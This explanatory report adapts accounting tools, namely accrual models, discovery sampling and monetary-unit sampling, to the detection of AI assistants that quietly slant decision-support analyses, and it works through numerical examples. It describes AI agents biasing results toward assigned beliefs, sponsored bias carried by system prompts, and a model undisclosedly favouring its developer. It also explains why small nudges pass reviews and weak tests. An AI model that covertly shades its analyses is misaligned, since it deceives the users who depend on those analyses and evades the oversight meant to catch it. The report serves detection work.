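# Detecting quiet manipulation of decision-support analyses by AI assistants: what accrual models and audit sampling can and cannot find

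## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Firms, public agencies and individuals now ask AI assistants to prepare the analysis behind a decision, such as what a project will cost, how likely a downturn is, or which supplier looks best. The person who asks usually still makes the decision, but whoever prepares the figures has considerable influence over it. An assistant could shift its figures slightly toward one conclusion while each output still looked reasonable. Here, a nudge means a small shift of an analysis in one direction that the evidence does not justify.

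Accountants have worked on a similar problem for decades. Investors judge company managers by earnings figures that the managers prepare themselves, and those figures contain many estimates. Managers have discretion over these estimates, and using it to move reported earnings toward a result they want is called earnings management. Researchers look for it with statistical models that estimate what a company's figures would have been without interference. The best known is the Jones model of 1991. Auditors check samples of records against invoices and contracts, often using monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar the same chance of selection. No published study appears to have applied either method to the output of an AI assistant. This report therefore reasons from accounting to AI, and its numbers for AI assistants are illustrative assumptions unless a named study measured them.

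### A running case

Suppose a firm has an assistant write 400 cost forecasts a year and uses them to choose between options, such as two vendors for the same machine. One hundred of the forecasts involve a vendor that the assistant favours, and each of these is 2% lower than the evidence supports. The other 300 have no such bias. "Favours" means only that the outputs lean towards that vendor, whatever the reason.

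On a $1,000,000 job, the nudge lowers the forecast by $20,000, to $980,000. If the rival vendor's honest forecast is $990,000, the nudge reverses the ranking and the firm buys the more expensive machine. If the rival's forecast is $900,000, the nudge doesn't change the decision. The nudge therefore does its damage when the forecasts are close and neither choice would surprise anyone.

A careful reader would struggle to catch a 2% nudge in a single forecast, because it is easy to hide in the list of assumptions. Setting the contingency allowance at 8% instead of 10% lowers the forecast by nearly that much, and plenty of honest estimators would choose 8%. Comparing the forecast with the eventual cost hardly helps. Assume that honest forecasts scatter around the eventual cost with a standard deviation of 10%, so that about two thirds land within 10% of it. An honest forecast then falls below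 the eventual cost half the time, and a nudged one 58% of the time. If one forecast turns out 7% too low, a miss of that size is only 1.13 times as likely from a nudged forecast as from an honest one, so the chance that this forecast is one of the 100 nudged ones rises from 25% to about 27%.

Expert review has a similar problem. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned AI agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions and gave both sides the same data. The agents' results leaned toward their assigned beliefs. A separate AI, asked to look for major methodological errors, still passed 137 of the 160 analyses. In a sample of 40, 31 passed by majority judgment of human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training. The reviewers worked from a structured summary with about as much detail as a published article. The summary described the analysis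 the agent had chosen but left out the many others it had tried and dropped.

Averaging many forecasts can reveal a bias that reading them does not, because errors in opposite directions cancel out while a consistent bias remains. The average error of 100 honest forecasts would typically be about 1% away from zero, so a 2% bias begins to show. However, it shows only in the set as a whole. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) compared many answers to prompts that differed only in one irrelevant detail. They could estimate what share of a model's answers was biased, but could not tell whether any particular answer was.

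### Error, bias and intent

A forecast can be wrong for three reasons. The first is honest error, as when the assistant misreads a table or steel prices rise after the forecast is issued. These errors fall in both directions. The second is unintended bias, which pushes forecasts in one direction. For example, an assistant whose training text contained mostly glowing reviews of a vendor might underestimate that vendor's overruns every time. The third is deliberate manipulation, in which the assistant changes the figure to influence the decision.

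Auditors know how hard it is to tell fraud from error. *AS 2401*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes the two by intent and describes management's intent as difficult to determine. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), identifies accounting estimates as an area where auditors struggle to tell whether a misstatement comes from fraud or error.

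It is not settled what intent would consist of in an AI model. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes two ways an agent can arrive at a conclusion it already believed. It may start with a strong belief, weigh the evidence fairly and end up near where it started, or it may keep trying statistical models until one supports the belief. Both can give the same final answer. To tell them apart, Yang had to check the logs of each run for which models the agent fitted and where it stopped looking, and still calls the evidence for the second, motivated kind suggestive.

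Yang also points out that using prior knowledge is not in itself a defect. If the favoured vendor finishes under budget more often than its rivals, a lower forecast is correct and is not a nudge.

A statistical test on outputs can therefore show the direction of a bias, but other evidence is needed to show whether anyone intended it. For example, the test can establish that forecasts touching one vendor run 2% lower than a model of clean forecasts predicts, but not why. The reason may hardly matter for the firm's budget, since the firm loses the same money either way, but it matters a great deal for what happens after the test. An unintended bias will probably persist until someone corrects it, while a party that wants a particular result may learn what the test measures and move the manipulation elsewhere.

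### Where a nudge can come from

The simplest source of a slanted analysis is what the user seems to want. A manager who writes "we are hoping to go with Vendor A, please cost it" has shown which answer would be welcome. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of language models on data with a known true effect. Prompts that encouraged a null result pulled the estimates toward zero, and prompts that encouraged a positive one usually inflated them.

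A nudge can also come from a goal set by the company that deploys the assistant. The usual channel is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the end user never sees, as *AISPA* (2026) stresses in its case for auditing them. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a suggestion to favour sponsoring airlines into the system prompt of 23 models. Eighteen of them recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user removed the effect on every model, but it singled out harmful sponsored products as the exception that matters for policy. A user also has to suspect something before adding such an instruction. OpenAI, for its part, states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that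 it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, while acknowledging that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict.

The preference may also belong to the model, with nobody in the conversation asking for it. Betley and colleagues had a user ask Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. The model gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer. This differs from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because the bias reflects the model's values rather than the user's.

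The origin of the manipulation matters for detection because a test compares cases in which the suspected party had a reason to manipulate with cases in which it had none. Accounting researchers call the marker that divides them a partitioning variable. A user's hopes are often clear from the request. A tester may have to guess a deployer's goals from its commercial ties. A model's own preferences are the hardest to identify because there may be no list of them, and a tester who tries one candidate after another will eventually find a difference by chance. In the running case, a firm that never sorts its forecasts by vendor will not find the nudge, however many forecasts it has.

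### Accruals and the room they leave

An accrual is the part of reported earnings that is not cash received or paid in the period. A firm might spend $900,000 in cash making goods, deliver them in December for $1,000,000, and give its customers until March to pay. A report of cash alone would show $900,000 going out that year and nothing coming in, even though the sale was profitable. Accounting rules therefore count the $1,000,000 as revenue in the year of the sale.

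Some customers will never pay, and the firm has to allow for that before it knows which ones. If it expects to lose 4% of the $1 million that customers owe, it books $40,000 of bad debts and reports earnings of $60,000. The accrual is earnings minus cash flow. Cash flow is minus $900,000, so the accrual is $960,000, which is the $1 million owed less the allowance.

Now the manager chooses the percentage, and past losses might support anything from 3% to 5%. At 3% the firm earns $70,000, and at 5% it earns $50,000. A manager whose bonus starts at $65,000 has a reason to prefer 3%, and an outsider who sees only that figure has no good grounds to object. But if $45,000 goes unpaid, the manager who allowed for $30,000 must book another $15,000 of losses the following year.

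Accounts need estimates, and no rule could remove this discretion without removing the estimates too. *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the international standard on auditing them, recognizes that managers must estimate amounts they cannot directly observe. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB's Latest 'Audit Focus' Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025), the PCAOB regards estimates as open to management bias because they rest on subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement. The AUASB guidance describes how earnings management can start with small adjustments to assumptions and grow under pressure into material fraud.

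The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, on evaluating audit results, covers the closest thing in accounting to a nudge. If an estimate is reasonable and follows the accounting rules, its difference from the best-supported figure does not ordinarily count as a misstatement, so slanted estimates can each pass when reviewed individually. But the standard also requires auditors to look at the estimates together and evaluate whether management is biased if each estimate is reasonable but the differences all move earnings in the same direction.

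A cost forecast from an assistant has the same structure. Evidence such as quoted prices, quantities and contract wage rates fixes one part of it. The rest depends on judgements, such as how large a contingency allowance to include or which past projects to treat as comparable, and an assistant can bias these slightly without contradicting any document. The accounting method carries over in outline. An expectation model predicts what the figure would be without manipulation, and the residual is the reported figure minus that prediction. For accruals, the residual is called the discretionary accrual. The name is misleading because, besides any manipulation, the residual includes honest judgement, unusual circumstances and the model's own errors.

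The analogy fails in at least two ways. Customers eventually pay or default, so a firm can check its bad-debt estimate against what happened, but it can check a cost forecast only for the option it picks. It never learns what the rejected machine would have cost, so one side of each comparison goes unchecked. The second difference makes detection easier, because a firm can give an assistant the same job twice with only the vendor's name changed and compare the answers, which it can't do with a finance director.

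### How often a test is wrong

Any test that flags suspicious cases makes two kinds of mistakes. The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the share of clean cases that it flags. The miss rate, or Type II error rate, is the share of manipulated cases that it fails to flag. Power is the chance that the test flags manipulation of a given size, which equals one minus the miss rate. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* likewise evaluates accrual models by how well they detect manipulation that is present and how they behave when there is none.

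A test's power depends heavily on the size of the shift it is meant to detect. In the example of the 400 forecasts, we assume for simplicity that the firm learns the eventual cost in every case and flags each forecast that was at least 16.4% too low. With the 10% scatter assumed earlier, this cut-off flags 5% of clean forecasts. It would catch a 30% shift about nine times in ten, but a 2% shift only 7.4% of the time.

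Someone holding a flagged forecast wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this one was really manipulated. The answer is the test's precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly manipulated, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that are manipulated:

precision = power × prevalence / (power × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the running case, 100 of the 400 forecasts are nudged, so prevalence is 25%. Precision is therefore 0.074 × 0.25 / (0.074 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75), or 33%. The test flags about 7 of the 100 nudged forecasts and 15 of the 300 clean ones. Picking forecasts at random would give a precision of 25%, so the test adds very little.

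Raising the test's power to 80% at the same false-alarm rate would raise precision to 84%. But if the assistant had nudged only 4 of the 400 forecasts, about six of every seven forecasts this stronger test flagged would still be false alarms. Prevalence also depends on what counts as a case. If a firm pools a year of forecasts into a single test, it is judging the assistant rather than each forecast, and the relevant prevalence is the share of assistants that nudge. Nobody knows that share in advance, so any precision quoted for such a test depends on a guess about it.

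## Audit sampling up to the 1990s: what a small sample can show about a large set of records

Early company auditors could often check every entry in the books. As companies grew, this became too expensive, and auditors turned to test checks, in which they examined, say, every transaction in March or every customer whose name began with B. These checks can find errors, but they give no statistical basis for estimating how many errors are in the unchecked records. A random sample provides that basis because every record has a known chance of selection.

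American accountants knew of random sampling by 1933, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey by a panel of the US National Research Council. They seem to have used it at first only to test controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent mistakes, such as a second signature on large payments. To test a control, the auditor only has to count how often staff skipped it. Estimating how many dollars of a balance were wrong was harder. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells began working on that problem in the late 1950s, and Tucker (1994) dates the firm's adoption of his sampling plan to 1962. Van Heerden had devised a similar method by 1961, but it was slow to reach American accountants.

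### The chance of finding a false record

Suppose that a share p of the records in a file are false and an auditor draws one at random. The chance that it is genuine is 1 − p. In a large file, taking out one record barely changes the mix that remains, so the chance of drawing n genuine records in a row is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case the sample contains at least one false record:

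chance of at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the records are false, ten draws give a 40% chance of finding at least one. The smallest sample that gives a 95% chance is 59 draws. For the same chance, the auditor needs 299 draws if 1% of the records are false, and 2,995 if one in a thousand is false. Auditors call this discovery sampling when they are looking for something that should never occur, such as a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist.

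The size of the file does not appear in the formula. A sample of 299 works about as well for 50,000 records as for 50 million, so a small sample can support a conclusion about a very large set. A small file needs a somewhat smaller sample, because each genuine record the auditor sets aside raises the share of false ones among those that remain. In a file of 400 records with four false ones, 211 draws are enough for 95% confidence, although that is more than half the file.

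A sample large enough to find a common problem can be far too small to find a rare one. A random sample of 60 records has about a 95% chance of including a false record if one in twenty is false, but only about a 6% chance if one in a thousand is. An auditor who samples at random will usually miss a fraud confined to a handful of records, unless something about those records leads the auditor to check them deliberately.

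### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors often find nothing wrong in a sample. They can then use the formula to set an upper limit on the false rate, by finding the rate p at which a sample of n records would come up clean only 5% of the time. This means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so np must be about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore roughly 3 divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 60 gives an upper limit of 5%, and a clean sample of 300 gives 1%. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

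The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, illustrates the same result with an example. If an auditor can tolerate a control failing 5% of the time and finds no failures in a sample of 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher failure rate is acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high.

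A clean sample shows only that a file with 5% or more false records would rarely have produced it. The file may still contain false records. The result also does not mean there is a 95% chance that fewer than 5% of the records are false, because that chance depends on how common false records are in files of this kind, just as the precision of a test depends on prevalence.

The calculation also requires random selection. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the UK edition of the international sampling standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), which reserves the term "statistical sampling" for samples that auditors select at random and evaluate with probability theory. Auditors may also choose items by judgement. The PCAOB accepts this too, but ordinarily expects such samples to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical sample.

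### Why auditors began to sample dollars

Counting false records does not tell an auditor how much money is at stake. The standard survey method for estimating that amount is to average the errors in the sample, scale the average up to the whole file, and add a margin of error based on how widely the errors vary. This method works poorly on accounts because most records are correct. Johnson, Leitch and Neter (1981) studied 55 sets of receivables, the amounts that customers owe a company, and found that the median share of items in error was 2.4%. In 26 inventory audits, the median was 15.4%. Ordinary accounts probably contain fewer errors, because these data sets were picked for their large number of errors, according to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*.

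A sample of 100 items from a typical set of these receivables would contain about two errors. If it contained none, the calculated variation and the margin of error would both be zero, as if the auditor had proved the balance exactly right. The margin of error can still be too small when the sample contains a few errors. Frost and Tamura (1987) simulated accounts in which 1% of items were too high and drew samples of 100. The true total error was above the upper end of a supposed 95% range 48.5% of the time, when it should have been above it 2.5% of the time. With samples of 800, it was still above the range 14.4% of the time.

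Stringer developed his alternative with Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, and presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. It was apparently the first use of what auditors now call dollar-unit or monetary-unit sampling. The auditor treats each dollar in the balance as a separate item and samples the dollars, so the discovery arithmetic applies to money instead of records.

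### Monetary-unit sampling step by step

Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $10 million. The auditor first sets the tolerable misstatement, which is the most error this balance could contain without making the accounts materially wrong once errors elsewhere are added. Accounts are materially wrong if they are wrong enough to influence a reasonable reader. Here the tolerable misstatement is $500,000, or 5% of the balance.

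If 5% of the dollars are false, the rule of three calls for a sample of 60:

sample size = 3 × $10,000,000 / $500,000 = 60

Dividing the balance by 60 gives an interval of about $166,667. The auditor lists the customer accounts with a running total, picks a random starting point inside the first interval, and from there takes every 166,667th dollar. Nobody can audit a single dollar, so the auditor checks the whole account that contains it. With a starting point of $100,000, the top of the list might look like this:

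| Account | Recorded amount | Running total | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $40,000 | none |
| B | $90,000 | $130,000 | 100,000th |
| C | $25,000 | $155,000 | none |
| D | $310,000 | $465,000 | 266,667th and 433,333rd |
| E | $2,000 | $467,000 | none |
| F | $150,000 | $617,000 | 600,000th |

An account's chance of selection is its recorded amount divided by the interval. That is 15% for account C and 1.2% for account E. Account D is larger than the interval, so it is certain to be selected. Auditors normally take accounts of that size out of the sample and examine them separately.

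A company gains little by splitting a false $500,000 into 250 accounts of $2,000 each. The auditor would probably not look at any particular account, but there is still about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 selected dollars falls in one of them. This protection fails if auditors skip items below a fixed size, a gap that managers at the hospital company HealthSouth exploited.

The method is much weaker at finding amounts that are too low. An account recorded at half its true value has half the chance of selection it should have, and no sample of recorded items can include an account missing from the books. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items, for example by looking through later payments for bills the company should already have recorded.

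### From the errors found to an upper limit

Now suppose that 58 of the 60 selected accounts are correct and two are too high. One is recorded at $20,000 but should be $15,000, so 25% of its recorded value is wrong. Auditors call this percentage the taint. The other is recorded at $50,000 but should be $45,000, a taint of 10%.

Each selected dollar represents $166,667 of the balance, so the auditor multiplies each taint by that interval. This gives $41,667 for one account and $16,667 for the other. The two errors total $10,000, but the best estimate of the error in the whole balance is $58,333.

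That estimate comes from only 60 dollars, and the true figure could be a good deal higher. Stringer's upper limit starts with the 3 from the rule of three and adds an allowance for each error. At 95% confidence the standard factors, from the Poisson distribution, are 3.00 for a sample with no errors, 4.75 for one error and 6.30 for two. One error therefore adds 1.75 and another adds 1.55. The auditor ranks the taints from largest to smallest and multiplies each by its increment:

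upper limit = $166,667 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.25 + 1.55 × 0.10) = $598,750

This is above the tolerable $500,000, so the auditor cannot accept the balance, even though the best estimate is less than an eighth of that amount. A sample of 60 is large enough only if the auditor finds no errors in it. If the auditor had checked 72 dollars and found the same two taints, the limit would have been $498,958. Auditors who expect some errors therefore plan a larger sample from the start. An auditor who did not plan a larger sample can extend the tests or ask management to investigate and correct the accounts.

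Stringer's limit is cautious because the 3.00 at the start is not multiplied by any taint, which amounts to assuming that any dollars the sample missed could be entirely false. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports strong evidence from simulations that the limit is at least as reliable as its stated confidence level, but also that it can greatly overstate the total error when the individual errors are small. Nobody had satisfactorily explained why the formula takes the form it does. A tighter alternative existed by 1977, but its inventors, using a large IBM mainframe, calculated it only for samples with up to seven errors.

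The overstatement matters for manipulation that is small and widespread. Suppose every account in the same $10 million balance is 2% too high, a total of $200,000. If the auditor spots the error in all 60 selected accounts, Stringer's limit is roughly $700,000, and the auditor would reject a balance whose true error is well within the tolerable amount. In practice, finding the same 2% error in all 60 accounts would alert the auditor to a problem without the formula.

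An auditor can learn more from patterns in the errors than from their total. If several errors involve the same location or product line, the FRC standard suggests that the auditor may pull out every item with that feature and test those further, and it notes that such errors may be intentional. The shared feature then works much like a partitioning variable, except that the auditor finds it in the sample instead of choosing it beforehand. The standard allows an auditor to treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances and with a high degree of certainty. If the paperwork for a selected item is missing and no other suitable check is possible, the item counts as an error.

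### Risk-based audits and smaller samples

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then set US auditing standards, issued *Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39* on sampling in 1981. It replaced two older sections of the standards and covered both statistical and judgement-based samples, without requiring auditors to use statistics. The AICPA soon issued another statement, on audit risk and materiality. It applied to periods beginning after June 30, 1984, according to the PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, which preserves its text. Auditors now had to decide how much to test a balance by judging how likely it was to be wrong and which other checks might catch the error.

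The appendix to AS 2315 still sets out this reasoning as a product of four risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling test risk

Audit risk is the chance that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement remains undetected after the audit. Inherent risk is how prone the balance would be to such an error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss the error. Analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's checks other than sampling, such as a comparison with last year's figures, miss it. The last term is the chance that the auditor's sample leads the auditor to accept the balance despite the error.

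In the standard's example, the auditor wants audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and judges that controls would miss the error half the time and the other checks 30% of the time. The acceptable risk that the sample misses it is then 33%, because 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. For the $10 million balance, this lowers the factor from 3 to 1.1 and the number of dollars sampled from 60 to 22. If the auditor puts control risk at 10% and analytical risk at 30%, their product is 3%, already below the 5% target, and the auditor may not need to sample.

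This saves work where the judgements are right, but it makes the sample depend on controls that the company's own managers run. If the managers are behind the false entries and can override the controls, control risk is actually 100%, and the chance of missing the error is 10%, twice what the auditor intended. If the other checks also fail, only the sample of 22 dollars remains, and it will miss the error about a third of the time. The PCAOB says that the model is not meant to include every factor that may influence these risks.

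The sampling rules have changed little since the 1980s. AS 2315 still lists the 1983 effective date of the 1981 statement. The AICPA now sets standards mainly for audits of private companies. Its current sampling section, AU-C 530, did not significantly change the requirements when it took effect in 2012, according to the practitioner's guide *AU 350*.

Recent reforms have mostly concerned other parts of the audit. The AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs' Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) announced the August approval of a new fraud standard that amends several others. The draft, the AICPA's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), had listed AU-C 530 among the sections to amend. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards (ISAs), proposed revising its standards on audit evidence, responses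 to risk and analytical procedures, but not ISA 530. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for final versions. In the United States, an amendment to one paragraph of AS 2315, on the errors that a larger sample cannot prevent, takes effect on December 15, 2026.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the same check on every item would have. Larger samples reduce this risk. The auditor may accept a balance that is materially wrong (a miss) or reject one that is sound (a false alarm). Both standards treat wrongful acceptance as the more serious mistake, because an auditor who wrongly rejects a balance will usually do more work and discover that it was sound.

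Non-sampling risk covers every other way of reaching the wrong conclusion, and it would remain even if the auditor checked the entire file. The auditor may choose an unsuitable procedure. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on the company's list will not reveal debts that the company left off. The auditor may also read a false document and fail to recognise that it is false.

The discovery formula can include this failure. If the auditor recognises a false record with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rp)^n. The following figures assume that 5% of records are false, and the recognition rates are illustrative:

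| Chance of recognising a false record | Chance that 60 items expose at least one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 10% | 26% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | no sample is enough |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each false record gives the auditor an independent chance of detecting the fraud. If one employee forged all the invoices in the same way, an auditor who is fooled by the first invoice will probably accept the rest, so checking more of them adds very little.

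AS 2315 holds that good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level, and its four-risk model assumes they have done so. This assumption is reasonable for an invoice, which an auditor can compare with a delivery note and a bank payment, but much less reasonable for an estimate. In the earlier example of bad debts, an auditor who checks the manager's 3% allowance against past losses will find it within the range those losses support, and selecting it more often would not change that. Similarly, a random sample of ten of the assistant's cost forecasts would include at least one nudged forecast 94% of the time, but a reviewer could still pass all ten.

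## Accrual models, 1985 to 2005: how they work and how small a manipulation they find

An auditor needs a company's own records to draw a sample, but outside researchers have only its published accounts. In the 1980s they began to build expectation models that predict a company's accruals from those accounts. The models can work without anyone recognising a false document, and in principle they can detect slanted estimates that would each pass an auditor's review.

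Researchers first need total accruals for the year. Bartov, Gul and Tsui (2000), in *Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications*, give the usual calculation from the balance sheet:

total accruals = change in current assets − change in cash − change in current liabilities + change in short-term debt − depreciation

Current assets include cash, inventory and customers' unpaid bills, while current liabilities are what the company must pay within a year. The formula excludes cash and borrowing because neither is an accrual. Depreciation spreads the cost of buildings and equipment over the years the company uses them, so it lowers earnings long after the company has paid for them.

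Researchers then divide the result by the company's total assets at the start of the year to compare large companies with small ones. *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* (Kothari, Leone and Wasley, 2002) reports that total accruals averaged −3% of assets across 122,798 company-years (one company's accounts for one year), mostly because of depreciation.

### Four predictions of normal accruals

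Normal accruals are those a company would have reported without manipulation. Paul Healy, who studied managers' bonus plans in 1985, predicted them from the average of earlier years. Linda DeAngelo's 1986 model uses only the year before. With every figure as a share of opening assets:

Healy: normal accruals = average accruals over the earlier years

DeAngelo: normal accruals = last year's accruals

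Bartov and colleagues point out that Healy's model assumes that accruals return to a long-run average after an unusual year, while DeAngelo's assumes that they follow a random walk, in which each change lasts until the next one. Suppose that a company's accruals were −4% of assets for a decade and rose to −1% last year. For this year, Healy's model predicts about −4% and DeAngelo's predicts −1%. If last year was a fluke, DeAngelo's model will make an honest return to −4% look like an attempt to depress earnings.

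Neither model takes account of what the company did this year. A company that sells more on credit will normally end the year with more unpaid bills, and one that owns more machinery will have more depreciation. Jennifer Jones included both effects in her 1991 model. With A for opening assets:

normal accruals / A = a × (1 / A) + b × (change in revenue / A) + c × (property, plant and equipment / A)

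Jones estimated the coefficients a, b and c separately for each company, using earlier years in which she assumed there was no systematic manipulation. Coefficient b is usually positive, because growing sales bring more unpaid bills and inventory, and c is usually negative because of depreciation.

Jones applied the model to US companies that stood to gain from import relief, such as higher tariffs on foreign competitors. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have harmed an industry, and low profits help to make that case. Managers therefore had a reason to report lower earnings during an investigation. Jones found that accruals in those years were lower than her model predicted, as she would expect if managers were holding earnings down. Her sample was small because few companies go through such an investigation.

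The choice of comparison also matters in import-relief cases, because all the domestic producers in an industry may gain from a tariff. If they all depress their earnings in the same year, the low figures will look normal in a model based on that industry's accruals for that year. Jones avoided this problem by comparing each company with its own past.

Her model has a weakness when managers manipulate revenue. Suppose a company keeps $1 in profit from every $20 of sales, and brings forward $20 million of credit sales from next year along with their costs. Earnings and accruals both rise by $1 million. But if b is 0.10, predicted normal accruals rise by $2 million, so the discretionary accrual falls by $1 million even though the company has inflated its earnings.

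Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney proposed a correction in 1995, now known as the modified Jones model. It subtracts the change in receivables from the change in revenue:

normal accruals / A = a × (1 / A) + b × ((change in revenue − change in receivables) / A) + c × (property, plant and equipment / A)

The coefficients still come from the original Jones model, and researchers make the subtraction only in the year under suspicion. In the example, both revenue and receivables rise by $20 million, so the prediction doesn't change and the full $1 million appears in the discretionary accrual. The drawback is that any growth in unpaid bills counts as suspect, even when a company has just found more customers who buy on credit.

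### One company-year from regression to residual

An invented company has opening assets of $500 million. During the year its current assets rise by $40 million, including $5 million of cash. Its current liabilities rise by $15 million, including $3 million of short-term debt, and depreciation is $20 million. Total accruals are therefore 40 − 5 − 15 + 3 − 20 = $3 million, or 0.6% of opening assets.

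A researcher takes the company's previous ten years and fits the Jones model by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Say this gives a = $1 million, b = 0.10 and c = −0.06. This year revenue grew by $60 million, and the company has $250 million of property, plant and equipment. The prediction is:

normal accruals / A = 1/500 + 0.10 × 60/500 − 0.06 × 250/500 = 0.002 + 0.012 − 0.030 = −0.016

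The model predicted accruals of −1.6% of assets, or −$8 million, and the company reported accruals of $3 million. The discretionary accrual is therefore $11 million, or 2.2% of assets.

The other models give different answers. Assume that receivables rose by $30 million, that accruals averaged −2% of assets in earlier years, and that they were −3% last year:

| Model | Predicted accruals | Reported accruals | Discretionary accrual |
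|---|---|---|---|
| Healy | −$10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| DeAngelo | −$15 million | $3 million | $18 million |
| Jones | −$8 million | $3 million | $11 million |
| Modified Jones | −$11 million | $3 million | $14 million |

These are large amounts for a company of this size. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance* (Feng, Shan and Taylor, 2017) puts average net income at about 4% of assets, which would be $20 million here. All four models leave unexplained accruals of more than half that amount. However, a researcher cannot conclude that managers added even $1 million without knowing how large the models' errors are when nobody has manipulated anything.

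Accrual models predict total accruals poorly. In the 2002 draft by Kothari and colleagues, total accruals had a standard deviation of 11.6% of assets, and the residuals from the Jones model had a standard deviation of 10.1%. The model therefore removes only about a quarter of the variance, and the rest remains in what researchers call discretionary accruals.

That draft used a version of the model that many researchers had adopted by then, which fits the coefficients to all companies in the same industry and year rather than to one company's history. Researchers can then study young companies and don't have to limit the sample to those that survived for a decade. But this version assumes that companies in an industry have similar operating cycles, meaning that they take about the same time to turn purchases into cash from customers. The company-by-company version assumes instead that a company's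 operating cycle hasn't changed over the years.

Bartov and colleagues compared the versions on 166 companies whose auditors had issued a qualified opinion (one that records a reservation about the accounts) and 166 similar companies with clean opinions. Every model except DeAngelo's separated the two groups to some extent. Once the researchers controlled for earnings performance and the auditors' risk of being sued, only the industry versions of the Jones and modified Jones models still did. Auditors can have reservations for reasons other than manipulation, so this is indirect evidence that the industry versions detect manipulation better.

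### Comparing cases with and without a motive

Since a residual contains so much besides manipulation, researchers rarely try to interpret it alone. McNichols and Wilson set out the usual comparison in 1988, with a partitioning variable they called PART. It equals 1 where the researcher expects manipulation and 0 elsewhere:

discretionary accrual = α + β × PART + error

Here α is the average discretionary accrual in cases with no expected manipulation, and β is how much higher the average is in the suspect cases. In Jones's study, PART would be 1 in the investigation years, and she hypothesized that β is negative.

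The comparison removes any error that affects both groups equally. If the model predicts accruals 1% too low for every company, the error changes α but not β. An error that differs between the groups does change β. For example, if companies under investigation have falling sales, and the model predicts accruals badly when sales fall, β will include that error even if every manager was honest.

A badly chosen marker can also hide manipulation. As Healy had noted, bonus plans can reward managers for raising earnings in some years and lowering them in others. For example, a manager who has already earned the maximum bonus may prefer to save profit for next year. If a researcher sets PART to 1 for every manager with a bonus plan, the upward and downward shifts can cancel, so the researcher has to separate the two situations before running the test. The marker may also include companies that didn't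 manipulate their accruals. If half the suspect companies raised accruals by 4% of assets and the rest left them alone, the average shift is only 2%.

McNichols and Wilson avoided some of the noise by studying a single accrual, the provision for bad debts. A researcher can predict this figure more closely than total accruals because it depends on a few things, such as how much customers owe and how many have defaulted before. But this method cannot detect a manager who inflates inventory instead.

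### The 1995 tests

By the mid-1990s researchers had several models but little evidence of how often the models were wrong. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney used four kinds of sample to test the four models above and a fifth based on the median accruals of other companies in the industry.

For the simplest set, they drew 1,000 company-years at random and marked them as suspect, although nothing distinguished them from other years. The models' false-alarm rate on this set was reasonably close to the intended 5%. The second set contained company-years with extremely good or bad performance, and the models flagged too many of them. For the third set, they took random company-years and added a known amount of manipulation, by delaying expenses or by bringing revenue forward with or without its costs. The last set consisted of companies that had faced enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange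 Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies.

The modified Jones model had the most power to detect manipulation, but all the models had low power when the manipulation was 1% to 5% of assets, the range that Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney considered economically plausible.

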